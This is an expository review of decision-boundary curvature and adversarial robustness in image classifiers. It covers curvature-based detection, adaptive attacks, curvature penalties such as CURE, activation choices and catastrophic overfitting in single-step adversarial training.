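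Computing every principal curvature takes too long for ImageNet, so the detector estimates their mean from random directions at the image itself. It averages this estimate over all the competing classes and compares the result with a threshold. With the best threshold, it was more than 95% accurate for the ImageNet network GoogLeNet. It needs no training on adversarial images. It can also guess the original label by choosing the class whose boundary has the most positive curvature. This guess was right for 92% of adversarial images with GoogLeNet, 88% with CaffeNet and 74% with VGG-19.

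The paper is inconsistent about the sign of the average curvature for natural images. The text says it is negative, but the results table labels it positive. The printed algorithm is consistent with the table, since it subtracts the logits in the opposite order to the paper's definition. The detector works either way because it only needs the sign to differ between natural and adversarial images, but the two versions imply opposite shapes for the boundary. Later measurements, described below, support the negative sign given in the text.

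A more serious problem is that Fawzi and colleagues tested the detector only on perturbations that were not designed to evade it. Simply multiplying DeepFool's perturbations for GoogLeNet by 2 and by 5 made detection less accurate, because the image moved away from the part of the boundary that the detector relies on. They suggest combining the method with detectors that work better on larger perturbations.

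An attacker who knows about the detector could search for an image that is mislabelled and has the expected curvature. There appears to be no published test of this, but similar detectors have performed poorly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) tested ten of them with attacks optimised to fool both the classifier and the detector. It concluded that the properties thought to distinguish adversarial examples are not intrinsic to them.

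*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes an attack on a defence that assumed no adversarial example could both keep its label under random noise and lie close to the decision boundary. The attack ran 100 PGD steps to reach a point where the network was confidently wrong, then moved slowly back towards the boundary until the image passed both tests. It reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the defence detected none of the images. The curvature detector's 95% is therefore evidence about the shape of the boundary near natural images, but it does not show that the detector would stop a determined attacker.

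### Many perpendicular routes to the boundary

Paiton and colleagues used the search for perpendicular adversarial directions described earlier to compare the decision boundaries of naturally and adversarially trained versions of two residual networks, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16. They searched for 50 such directions around each CIFAR-10 test image, and for every image the boundary was close by in all 50.

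They report accuracy at several perturbation lengths for the first ten directions. Dividing each accuracy by the accuracy on unmodified images shows for how many images out of 100 a perturbation of that length was enough to fool the classifier. Lengths are l2 norms, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Length | Natural training, 1st direction | Natural training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
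|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

For the naturally trained network, a length of 0.25 was enough for 89 images even in the tenth direction. The distance grew with each further direction, but mostly over the first few. The perturbations became visible at about the twentieth direction for the adversarially trained network and only beyond the fiftieth for the naturally trained one.

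The boundary also stayed close to the image between these directions. Along random combinations of them, its distance usually varied smoothly, although for some images the boundary was much further away between two directions than along either one. In the adversarially trained network, the furthest boundary points were closer relative to the longest perpendicular perturbation, so the distance to the boundary varied less.

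These distances help determine the sign of the curvature. If two perpendicular perturbations of nearly the same length d lead to the same wrong class, the point halfway between the two perturbed images is only about 0.71d from the original. If the nearest boundary point is also about d away, this midpoint must still have the correct label, so the boundary passes outside it and curves around the image. Paiton and colleagues report that curvature in these subspaces tends to be negative for naturally trained networks, which fits their stated definition of the sign. They also found more negative mean curvature across the full image space, which agrees with the prose of Fawzi and colleagues.

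### Which explanations the distances rule out

Paiton and colleagues say their results contradict two earlier hypotheses. One, which they attribute to Szegedy and colleagues, is that adversarial examples are isolated points or pockets. The other, which they attribute to a 2019 paper by Tao Yu and colleagues, is that sharp spikes in the boundary cause adversarial examples. The evidence against spikes is good, because a single narrow spike could bring the boundary close to an image in one direction, but not in 50 perpendicular directions and most of the combinations between them.

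Paiton and colleagues also see support for the view that adversarial examples fill dense regions of image space. That is true within the subspaces they searched, but each subspace covers only 50 of the 3,072 available directions (1.6%). A random perturbation has about 13% of its length in such a subspace. Adversarial examples can therefore be plentiful in the directions an attacker chooses and still be rare among images with random noise, as Szegedy and colleagues observed.

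### Curvature near images and after adversarial training

Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature of the ResNet-50's decision boundary at points between a test image and its adversarial version, and at points between two test images. The mean curvature was larger in magnitude near the adversarial examples. Every point had both positive and negative principal curvatures, so the boundary is saddle-shaped there, as it was in the older networks.

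The most direct evidence linking curvature with attacks came from measuring curvature within subspaces. The principal curvatures were more extreme in subspaces spanned by adversarial directions than in random subspaces of the same dimension. In this measurement, all the adversarial directions after the first lie along the boundary, which avoids the problem with the projection results of Fawzi and colleagues.

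The search favours curved directions, however, because it can find many perpendicular routes only where the boundary is curved. Some excess curvature in adversarial subspaces therefore results from how the researchers chose those subspaces. The measured curvature can explain how a perpendicular route to the boundary can be short, but not why the first and shortest route is short, because that route would exist even if the boundary were flat.

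Adversarial training flattened the boundary both near the images and between pairs of test images, with a larger effect near the images. The difference between the two kinds of training was large in adversarial subspaces and smaller in random ones. Paiton and colleagues conclude that their results support the earlier claim by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that vulnerability increases with curvature.

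Greater distance to the boundary may account for part of the flattening. Magnifying the whole boundary by a factor of 8 around an image would multiply every distance by 8 and divide every curvature by 8 without changing the shape. In the table above, the median distance rises from slightly more than 0.1 to between 0.5 and 1, so the limit of −1/d on negative curvature at a typical image shrinks from nearly −10 to between −2 and −1. Multiplying each curvature by the distance to the boundary before comparing the networks would separate a change of shape from a change of scale. Paiton and colleagues do not report this product, but the relative variation in distance, which does not depend on scale, is smaller after adversarial training. This suggests that the shape changed too.

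### Training method against architecture

The training method had a much larger effect than the network architecture. The two naturally trained networks had similar boundary distances despite their different sizes. The adversarially trained WideResNet was further from its boundary than the other adversarially trained network, and is also more robust, but this difference was far smaller than the one between natural and adversarial training. The curvature profiles were largely consistent across the two architectures.

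This comparison covers only two residual network designs, and the two adversarially trained networks also differed in training details. The small image samples and single training runs mentioned earlier also limit the curvature results, and Paiton and colleagues leave networks with ReLU activations for future work. The older results for LeNet and NiN also show a few strongly curved directions and a bias towards negative curvature, which makes it less likely that the smooth ELU activations alone produced the main pattern.

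### The classes on the other side

The search also showed which wrong labels lie near an image. For each class of test image, Paiton and colleagues calculated the entropy of the wrong labels found in the first 50 directions. Entropy is zero if every direction leads to the same wrong label and highest if the directions are spread evenly over all the wrong labels.

For the ResNet-50, adversarial training increased the entropy for eight of the ten classes, all but birds and ships. The average rose from 1.52 to 1.70. If these values use natural logarithms, this is like going from 4.6 equally common wrong labels to 5.5. The largest increase was for deer, from 1.41 to 1.98. For the WideResNet, the average rose only from 1.59 to 1.66, and the entropy increased for six classes, one of them by 0.01. With ten images per class and one training run per network, the WideResNet result is weak evidence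 of any change.

Paiton and colleagues interpret the more even spread as making the arrangement of classes less meaningful, because the classes near an image are less often the ones that resemble it. They also observed that the perturbations themselves looked more meaningful after adversarial training. For example, when the adversarially trained network misclassified a ship as a car, the perturbation had added shapes like wheels. The two observations are compatible because a network can require visible features of a car before it changes its label to "car", even if "car" is one of many classes near the ship.

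### Handwritten digits

Paiton and colleagues found most of these patterns in 500 images from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, too. The boundary was much further from the images, however. With natural training, about 98% of digits had an adversarial example within a distance of 2, compared with 0.25 for the same share of CIFAR-10 images. The curvatures were smaller overall than on CIFAR-10, as one would expect if the boundary had a similar shape at a larger scale. But the adversarially trained MNIST network had a more curved boundary within adversarial subspaces than its CIFAR-10 counterpart.

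The search also found fewer directions for the digits. It found fewer than 30 for more than 95% of them, but at least 50 for every CIFAR-10 image. The pixel limits are a likely reason, since many of the adversarial digits lay in a thin region between the decision boundary and the edge of the permitted pixel range. The lower count may therefore reflect these limits more than the geometry of the network.

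### Curvature measured from labels alone

All the measurements so far require access to the network's gradients. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (Sun, 2025) builds on an existing black-box attack to estimate the curvature of the decision boundary using only the network's answers to submitted images. Across a wide range of classifiers, Sun found a statistical connection between boundary curvature and robustness, and also used the curvature estimates to improve the attack. The finding extends the evidence beyond the four CIFAR-10 networks of Paiton and colleagues, but the same question of scale applies, because shrinking a boundary toward the image without changing its shape also makes it more curved.

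*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* follows the boundary in a similar setting, where the attacker sees only the predicted label. The attack chooses a first direction from the image's frequency pattern and finds where that direction crosses the boundary. It then reverses the perturbation's sign in blocks of pixels, keeping the changes that bring the crossing closer to the image. The images along this path lay in regions of higher average curvature, but the paper used the Hessian of the loss as a stand-in for the boundary's curvature. Estimates like Sun's at successive points on the path would show whether the boundary itself becomes more curved.

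## Training experiments that lower the curvature

Adversarially trained networks have flatter loss surfaces and decision boundaries than naturally trained ones, but measuring networks after training cannot show whether the flatness makes them robust. Adversarial training also reduces the slope of the loss, lowers the network's confidence and pushes the boundary away from the images. Each of these changes can reduce measured curvature, so low curvature could be a by-product of robustness. To test whether low curvature causes robustness, researchers have reduced curvature by other means and then attacked the resulting networks.

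### A penalty on changes in the gradient

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed a training penalty called CURE, for curvature regularization. They started from tr(H²), the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the input Hessian. Estimating it by averaging ‖Hz‖² over many random directions z at every update would take too many gradients, and only a few eigenvalues are large, so they penalised a single direction that they expected to be strongly curved. For each training image x, the method works as follows:

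1. Compute the gradient ∇ℓ(x), keep only the sign of each component, and scale the result to length 1. This gives z.
2. Move the image a distance h along z and compute the gradient there.
3. Multiply ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖² by a fixed weight and add it to the ordinary loss at x.
4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the total.

For the two-pixel loss used earlier, ℓ(a, b) = 2a + 0.5b + 4b², both slopes are positive, so z is (1, 1)/√2 and the penalty is 32h². Reducing the curvature of 8 along b lowers the penalty, but changing the slopes of 2 and 0.5 has no effect on it as long as both stay positive.

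Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the signs of the gradient's components because they planned to test the networks with l∞ attacks. Using the gradient itself gave almost identical results. CURE only limits how much the gradient changes between the original image and the displaced one, whereas adversarial training minimises the loss at the displaced image.

They applied the penalty to naturally trained networks for 20 more epochs, raising h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy on unmodified images and under a 20-step PGD attack with an l∞ limit of 8.

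| Network and images | Natural training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, unmodified | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28×10, unmodified | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet-28×10, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

The figures for adversarial training come from Mądry and colleagues, who trained their networks separately, so small differences between the last two columns mean little. On photographs of house numbers, CURE raised a ResNet-18's accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack with a limit of 12 from 0.9% to 28.4%, compared with a published figure of 33% for adversarial training.

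Fine-tuning with CURE gave the network a curvature profile that closely resembled that of the adversarially fine-tuned network. The estimated sum of squared eigenvalues fell during training, even though the penalty covered only one direction per image. Accuracy under attack rose at the same time. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that lower curvature drives the robustness of adversarially trained networks.

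CURE does not fully separate curvature from slope, however. A naturally trained network is confident about most of its training images, so ∇ℓ(x) is close to zero there and the penalty is nearly ‖∇ℓ(x + hz)‖², the squared slope a short distance away. Training can also lower the penalty by shrinking the logits. In the linear two-class model, suppose an image is at distance 1 from the boundary, with h = 1 and z pointing straight at the boundary. Reducing the length of w from 10 to 1 then lowers the penalty from 25 to 0.05 without moving the boundary.

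Shrinking the logits cannot explain CURE's accuracy under attack, because it leaves every predicted label unchanged. But Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do not report how CURE changed the length of the gradient, so part of the gain in accuracy may come from a shorter gradient rather than lower curvature.

### Checks for gradient masking

If CURE had merely made the gradients misleading, PGD would fail to find adversarial examples that still existed nearby. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked for this in two ways, one of which was to give PGD more steps. The WideResNet's accuracy fell only from 41.4% with 20 steps to 41.1% with 40, and stayed there with 100.

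Second, they attacked the network with SPSA, which estimates slopes from the loss at randomly displaced images instead of using the network's gradients. Misleading gradients would have given SPSA an advantage over PGD, but accuracy under SPSA was 44.5%, higher than under PGD. The two attacks also reduced the margin between the logits by similar amounts on all but a few of 1,000 sampled images.

These checks make severe masking unlikely, but later tests are stricter. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combined four attacks into AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD with no settings to tune. One maximises the cross-entropy loss, and the other maximises a loss that does not change when the logits are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest successful perturbation, and the fourth, Square Attack,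 uses no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. The accuracy of the adversarially trained ImageNet networks described earlier fell by three to five percentage points when AutoAttack replaced ten-step PGD. If CURE's WideResNet lost as much, its accuracy under AutoAttack would be in the high 30s.

Robust accuracy has also risen since CURE, which reached 36.3% with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255. In March 2026, *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* reported 54.8% for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on the same dataset and with the same limit, under the stronger AutoAttack. Higher accuracy is possible, because a wider network in the same paper was more robust than ResNet-18 when both had the same training.

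### A less favourable repeat of CURE

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts trained their own CURE networks to compare with their second-order method, which penalises the rise in loss at a perturbation chosen using slope and curvature. They made the CURE penalty, and a separate penalty on the gradient alone, as strong as they could while keeping accuracy on unmodified images close to that of adversarial training. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results under ten-step PGD, with separate networks for each kind of limit on the perturbation.

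| Training | Unmodified (l∞ networks) | l∞ limit of 8/255 | Unmodified (l2 networks) | l2 limit of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 94.5% | 0.2% | 94.5% | 6.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 82.5% | 6.5% | 89.2% | 32.3% |
| CURE | 81.1% | 23.0% | 88.3% | 54.6% |
| Second-order perturbation | 82.7% | 50.5% | 88.7% | 66.9% |
| Adversarial, ten steps | 81.7% | 51.5% | 89.0% | 68.8% |

CURE's 23.0% accuracy under attack in the repeat experiment is well below the original 36.3% and 41.4%, even though ten-step PGD is weaker than the original 20-step attack. The networks in the repeat experiment must therefore be less robust than the original ones. Attacking the margin between the logits instead of the loss lowered the accuracy only to 22.4%.

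The finite-difference step may explain part of the gap, because an h of 1.5 can be tiny or large depending on the pixel scale. Tuning may also matter, since Tsiligkaridis and Roberts tuned both the step and the penalty strength for their own method but describe tuning only the strength for CURE. Until someone repeats the original experiment with its exact settings, 36.3% and 41.4% are better treated as results CURE can reach than as its typical performance.

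The second-order method came within one percentage point of adversarial training under the l∞ attack. But it cannot show that low curvature alone is enough for robustness, because it lowers the loss at a perturbed image and so closely resembles adversarial training with a different attack.

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts also tested their perturbation v, which maximises the second-order approximation to the loss, as an attack in its own right. Let L_A be the highest loss within the limit ε, and L_Q the loss at x + v. They prove that

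|L_A − L_Q| ≤ 2ε‖∇ℓ‖ + 2ε²‖H‖ + ε³M/3,

where M bounds the third derivatives of the loss. The first two terms are unnecessary. No perturbation beats v on the second-order approximation, so L_A can exceed L_Q only through the approximation's error, which the last term covers. An attack based on slope and curvature at the image is therefore nearly optimal wherever the curvature changes little within the limit, however large that curvature is.

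In the l2 experiments, this attack was slightly more successful than ten-step PGD against the robust networks, including the one trained with CURE, but much less successful against the naturally trained network. The Hessian at an image therefore predicts the loss over the distance of an attack well in a robust network but poorly in a natural one.

### Penalising departures from a straight line

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, avoid second derivatives and the choice of a step h. Their measure is the largest error that the linear approximation makes anywhere within the attack limit ε:

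γ(ε, x) = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x)|, over all perturbations δ within ε.

For a quadratic loss and an l2 limit of ε, γ is ε² times half the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian. For the two-pixel loss, γ is 0.04 when ε is 0.1 and 1.44 when ε is 0.6. Unlike the Hessian at the image, γ also includes bends farther from the image, such as creases between the linear regions of a ReLU network.

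The case for penalising γ is a short inequality. For every δ within the limit,

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x).

At a distance of 0.1, the two-pixel loss can rise by at most 0.21. The inequality gives a limit of about 0.25, with up to 0.21 from the slope term and about 0.04 from γ. At a distance of 0.6, the loss can rise by at most 1.97 and the limit is 2.68, more than half of which comes from γ.

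The inequality also shows why reducing γ alone is not enough. If γ is zero, the loss is exactly linear within the limit, but a steep slope can still raise it past the level at which the label changes. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts describe the training method as minimising an upper bound on the worst-case loss with several PGD steps. Training has to limit both the slope and the departure from linearity to lower this bound reliably.

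The search for δ makes the method more like adversarial training than CURE is. In adversarial training, PGD looks for the highest loss, whereas here it looks for the largest departure from a straight line. To measure γ on trained networks, Qin and colleagues ran 50 PGD steps, and they found that γ was lower in networks trained against stronger attacks. This agrees with the linearity measurements on ImageNet transformers in an earlier section. (*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) uses a similar penalty for single-step training.)

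### Penalising the largest eigenvalue

CURE assumes that the direction given by the gradient is strongly curved. Mustafa and colleagues instead search for the most curved direction. For each competing class, let F be the logit difference and H_F its Hessian. In the l2 case, they add

‖∇F(x)‖ + λ‖H_F v‖

to the training loss, where v is the unit direction that makes the second term largest. At that direction, ‖H_F v‖ is the largest eigenvalue in absolute size.

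At each update, Mustafa and colleagues used ten steps of gradient ascent to search for the v that maximizes ‖H_F v‖, then held v fixed while they adjusted the network's weights. Danskin's theorem justifies holding v fixed. If the maximizing v is unique, a small change in the weights changes the maximum at the same rate as it changes ‖H_F v‖ for that v. The search uses exact Hessian-vector products, so the network needs a smooth activation. They replaced ReLU with Swish, z/(1 + e^(−z)), and removed the max-pooling layers.

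Setting λ to zero leaves only the penalty on the slope, a useful baseline for judging the curvature term. The experiments used settings that kept accuracy on unmodified images at 99% or more for handwritten digits and 88% or more for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. The reported accuracy under attack is the lower of the results from two 50-step PGD attacks, each with ten random starts.

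On the digits, both penalties and adversarial training worked well against perturbations of length up to 4. Against longer perturbations, the version with the curvature term was the most robust. On the clothing pictures, this version was more robust than the slope penalty but less robust than adversarial training up to length 4.

This is some of the most direct evidence that penalising curvature helps beyond penalising slope alone. However, the test was preliminary and used easy images, and the two versions penalised the slope by different amounts. For the digits, the chosen slope weight was 0.02 with the curvature term and 0.2 without it.

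Mustafa and colleagues also tested CURE's assumption on an undefended digit classifier. For most images, the product of H_F and the gradient direction had a norm clearly smaller than H_F's largest eigenvalue. The difference was typically about 5, and much greater for some images. They concluded that the gradient is a poor substitute for the most curved direction.

The finding is compatible with the alignment that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured. That alignment was only moderate before adversarial fine-tuning and much closer afterwards, so the gradient may be a rough substitute at the start of training and a better one later. The two groups also measured different functions, since the Hessian of a logit difference doesn't include the curvature that the softmax adds along the gradient.

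### What a slope penalty achieves by itself

In the comparison by Tsiligkaridis and Roberts, the gradient penalty gave almost no protection under the l∞ attack. But Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained an ImageNet transformer with such a penalty and came within five percentage points of adversarial training under AutoAttack. They traced the method's success to smooth activations.

To test this, they took a trained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLU activations with GELU or SiLU (another name for Swish). The change reduced accuracy to zero, so they retrained each modified network for three epochs, and did the same for the ReLU version. They then trained copies of each network for 50 epochs, either with the gradient penalty or adversarially.

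| Activation | Gradient penalty, unmodified | Gradient penalty, AutoAttack | Adversarial, unmodified | Adversarial, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Smooth activations raised robust accuracy by about 23 percentage points with the gradient penalty but by only one or two with adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues point out that the gradient of a ReLU network is not differentiable, so gradient descent on a gradient penalty may not work.

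The structure of the exact Hessian suggests a more specific mechanism. Reducing a gradient penalty requires differentiating the network's input gradient with respect to its weights. In a ReLU network, the input gradient jumps at the creases between linear regions, and automatic differentiation does not account for this. An update can therefore move an image into a different linear region where the slope is steep again. With a smooth activation, the gradient changes continuously, so a small slope at an image also limits the slope nearby.

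Their results also show that low curvature does not require a curvature penalty. The transformer trained with the gradient penalty, which penalises only the slope, had nearly the same normalised curvature as the adversarially trained one. Slope and curvature both fell, as they may have with CURE.

In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network so that the gradients of its logits were strongest along the edges of objects in the image. They did not penalise slope or curvature, or limit the size of these gradients. The network correctly labelled 76.8% of unmodified images and 35.0% under AutoAttack. They suggest that this kind of alignment directly causes robustness. It remains an open question whether the training also reduced slope or curvature.

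### Building networks with less curvature

One can also lower curvature by changing the parts of the network that produce it instead of adding a penalty. Srinivas and colleagues divide a network's curvature into contributions from the curvature and slope of each layer. They control both because, by the chain rule described earlier, a bend in a late layer has a larger effect when the earlier layers are steep.

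Srinivas and colleagues limit the curvature of the activation functions by using centred-softplus, a variant of softplus. Plain softplus, ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, has a peak second derivative of β/4 and equals ln 2/β when z is zero. Lowering β therefore reduces the curvature but raises the output at zero. With β = 0.1, the peak second derivative is 0.025, but an input of zero gives an output of 6.9, and such offsets would accumulate over many layers. Centred-softplus subtracts this offset. To limit the slopes of the layers, they also restrict how much each batch-normalisation layer can stretch its input.

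They report that, without adversarial training, their networks had much lower curvature, more stable gradients and somewhat better robustness than standard networks, with similar accuracy on unmodified images. This is evidence that lower curvature can help, but the method also limits the slopes of the layers, so it does not isolate the effect of curvature either.

*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Singla, Singla and colleagues, 2021) found that, in adversarially trained networks, activation functions with low curvature reduced the gap between training and test accuracy, both on unmodified images and under attack. This held for the smooth SiLU and for LeakyReLU, which keeps a reduced slope for negative inputs and so bends less sharply at zero than ReLU. Networks with low-curvature activations also showed no double descent, a pattern in which test error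 falls, rises and then falls again.

A smaller gap does not always mean higher test accuracy, because the gap also shrinks if training accuracy falls. SiLU beat ReLU by 1.8 percentage points under attack after adversarial training in the ResNet-50 experiment above, but was 3.3 points worse than ReLU in the 2026 activation study.

### The best second derivative for an activation

*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* varied the sharpness of the activation using three families of smooth functions, each with an adjustable parameter α. The second derivative peaks at α/4 for softplus, α/2 for a version of Swish, and α for a third, more complicated function. The study trained networks adversarially with α from 1 to 50 and tested them with AutoAttack at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

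For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the three families gave different results at the same α, but their robust accuracies were nearly the same at the same peak second derivative, for peaks below 15. Robust accuracy was highest for peaks between 4 and 10. The same range was best for a wider network, for CIFAR-100 and for two other methods of adversarial training, though each setting had only one training run. The table compares several activations on CIFAR-10.

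| Activation | Peak second derivative | Unmodified | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | infinite at the crease | 85.2% | 51.4% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 84.9% | 51.7% |
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.4% | 43.1% |
| Swish, α = 1 | 0.5 | 82.5% | 48.1% |
| Swish, α = 14 | 7.0 | 87.2% | 54.8% |
| Softplus, α = 28 | 7.0 | 86.7% | 54.6% |

Raising the activation's peak curvature from 0.5 to 7 made Swish networks more accurate and more robust, so a flatter activation is not always better. Peak curvature alone does not determine robustness, however, since ELU has a higher peak than GELU but was 8.6 percentage points less robust.

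Each activation function in these families has the form φ(αz)/α, so changing α has the same effect as multiplying the weights and offsets that feed a layer by a constant and dividing the weights leaving it by the same constant. Networks with different α can therefore represent the same functions. The paper suggests that activations with a low peak are too close to linear and limit what the network can represent, which cannot be literally true for these families. The best α probably depends on how training starts and how it limits the size of the weights.

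The paper explains the drop in robustness beyond 10 by curvature over the weights, not over the images. The root mean square of the weight Hessian's diagonal entries was lowest for peaks between 4 and 10. However, the paper measured this in naturally trained networks, while its robustness figures come from adversarially trained ones. The study is useful for choosing an activation, but it does not show that the best activations gave the lowest input curvature.

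### Learning rate and the stability of explanations

Low normalised curvature also keeps a simple attribution map stable under small changes to the image, even where it does not prevent wrong labels. An attribution map marks the pixels behind a network's decision, and the simplest kind is the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels. A small change δ to the image changes this gradient by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian. Relative to the gradient's length, the change is at most the normalised curvature times ‖δ‖.

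*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (May 2026) lowers input curvature by raising the learning rate, which scales each weight update. If the loss has curvature k along some direction in weight space, an update with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum along that direction by 1 − ηk. That distance grows when k exceeds 2/η, so a high learning rate drives training out of sharply curved minima. The paper uses the link between weight curvature and input curvature to predict more stable attribution maps.

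It measures sensitivity by searching for a small perturbation that turns the map as far as possible while keeping the class probabilities nearly the same. Zero means the map does not change, and the maximum is about 2. If the probabilities barely change, 0.61 corresponds to a turn of about 36°, and 0.10 to about 6°. The table shows results for Imagenette, which has ten classes.

| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
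|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Smoother activation, after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

The high learning rate stabilised the maps about as well as the gradient penalty did, without the extra computation. The paper calls the gradient penalty "explicit curvature regularization", although the formula penalises the slope. Sensitivity needs to be read alongside accuracy, because replacing the ResNet's activation after training (last row) made its map perfectly stable but reduced its accuracy to chance.

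The theory linking learning rate to input curvature relies on the strong assumptions that training is close to convergence and that a certain ratio of layer outputs to weights and slopes does not fall as the learning rate rises. The batch-size experiment by Yao and colleagues also showed that curvature over the weights and curvature over the images do not always rise and fall together.

The stability gained from a high learning rate often does not extend to maps made from a transformer's attention weights, which show how strongly the network combines information from different parts of the image. Softmax makes these weights sum to 1. With a high learning rate, they concentrate on fewer parts, and a small perturbation can then change them a lot. In tests with an unnormalised form of attention, a high learning rate made the maps more stable, but the effect depended heavily on the activation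 function. None of these experiments measured accuracy under attack, so they do not show that a higher learning rate makes the predicted labels harder to change.

### How much of adversarial training's gain remains

One way to compare the penalties is by the share of adversarial training's improvement that each one achieves. Each share below is the penalty's gain in accuracy over natural training, divided by adversarial training's gain in the same comparison.

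| Penalty and source | Attack limit | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| CURE, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, ResNet-18 | l∞, 8/255 | 83% |
| CURE, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, WideResNet | l∞, 8/255 | 90% |
| CURE, Tsiligkaridis and Roberts | l2, 0.5 | 77% |
| CURE, Tsiligkaridis and Roberts | l∞, 8/255 | 44% |
| Gradient penalty, Tsiligkaridis and Roberts | l2, 0.5 | 41% |
| Gradient penalty, Tsiligkaridis and Roberts | l∞, 8/255 | 12% |
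| Gradient penalty, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, transformer | l∞, 1/255 | 99% |
| Gradient penalty, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, transformer | l∞, 2/255 | 98% |
| Gradient penalty, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, transformer | l∞, 4/255 | 92% |

On CIFAR-10, CURE does not account for between a tenth and rather more than half of the gain, depending on whose networks are used. In Tsiligkaridis and Roberts's comparison, CURE performed much better than the gradient penalty at nearly the same accuracy on unmodified images. This suggests that limiting the change in the gradient adds something to limiting the gradient itself. It does not show that low curvature is enough, because CURE can also reduce the slope.

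The shares fall as the attack's perturbations get longer. For CIFAR-10, the l∞ limit of 8/255 allows perturbations more than three times as long as the l2 limit of 0.5. For the transformer, the gap to adversarial training grew from 0.4 percentage points at 1/255 to 4.5 at 4/255, though adversarial training at a smaller limit might have widened the gap at 1/255. One would expect this pattern if the penalties control the loss near the image but not its curvature farther away, while adversarial training acts on the loss near the attack limit.

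Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues similarly suggest that CURE's shortfall may come from effects beyond second order, although they allow that better settings might eliminate it. A cleaner experiment would lower curvature while holding the average gradient length fixed, then measure curvature and gradient length at several distances, as well as accuracy under AutoAttack.

Most of the penalties reduced accuracy on unmodified images about as much as adversarial training did. CURE lowered it by 13.7 percentage points for the ResNet-18 and by 11.5 for the WideResNet. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts tuned their penalties to match adversarial training on unmodified images, so their similar figures are not independent evidence. For the ImageNet transformer, the gradient penalty lowered accuracy on unmodified images by 6.4 points. Strengthening the penalty lowered it by about 1.5 more and raised robust accuracy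 by 0.9. Changes to the network itself reduced accuracy less. The low-curvature networks kept their accuracy, and in adversarial training the best activation function in the 2026 study gave accuracy 2.0 points higher than ReLU on unmodified images and 3.4 points higher under attack.

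## The sudden failure of single-step adversarial training

PGD training takes a lot of computation, so many researchers have tried to train on FGSM examples instead, which need only one extra gradient. This often works for a while and then fails. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to 0%, even on the training images.

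*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes a typical case from training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an l∞ limit of 8/255. Around epoch 23, the network's test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Anyone monitoring only FGSM accuracy would have seen an improvement. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) reports the same failure with a one-step DeepFool-type attack as well.

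### A loss that bends before the FGSM point

A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Let t be the amount by which FGSM changes each pixel value on the 0–255 scale, with the original image at t = 0 and the training example at t = 8. Suppose there are two classes, so the predicted label is wrong when the loss exceeds 0.69. The loss could be linear, 0.30 + 0.04t, or curved, 0.30 + 0.80t − 0.10t².

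| Change t | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight loss | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Bent loss | 0.30 | 1.50 | 1.90 | 1.50 | 0.30 |

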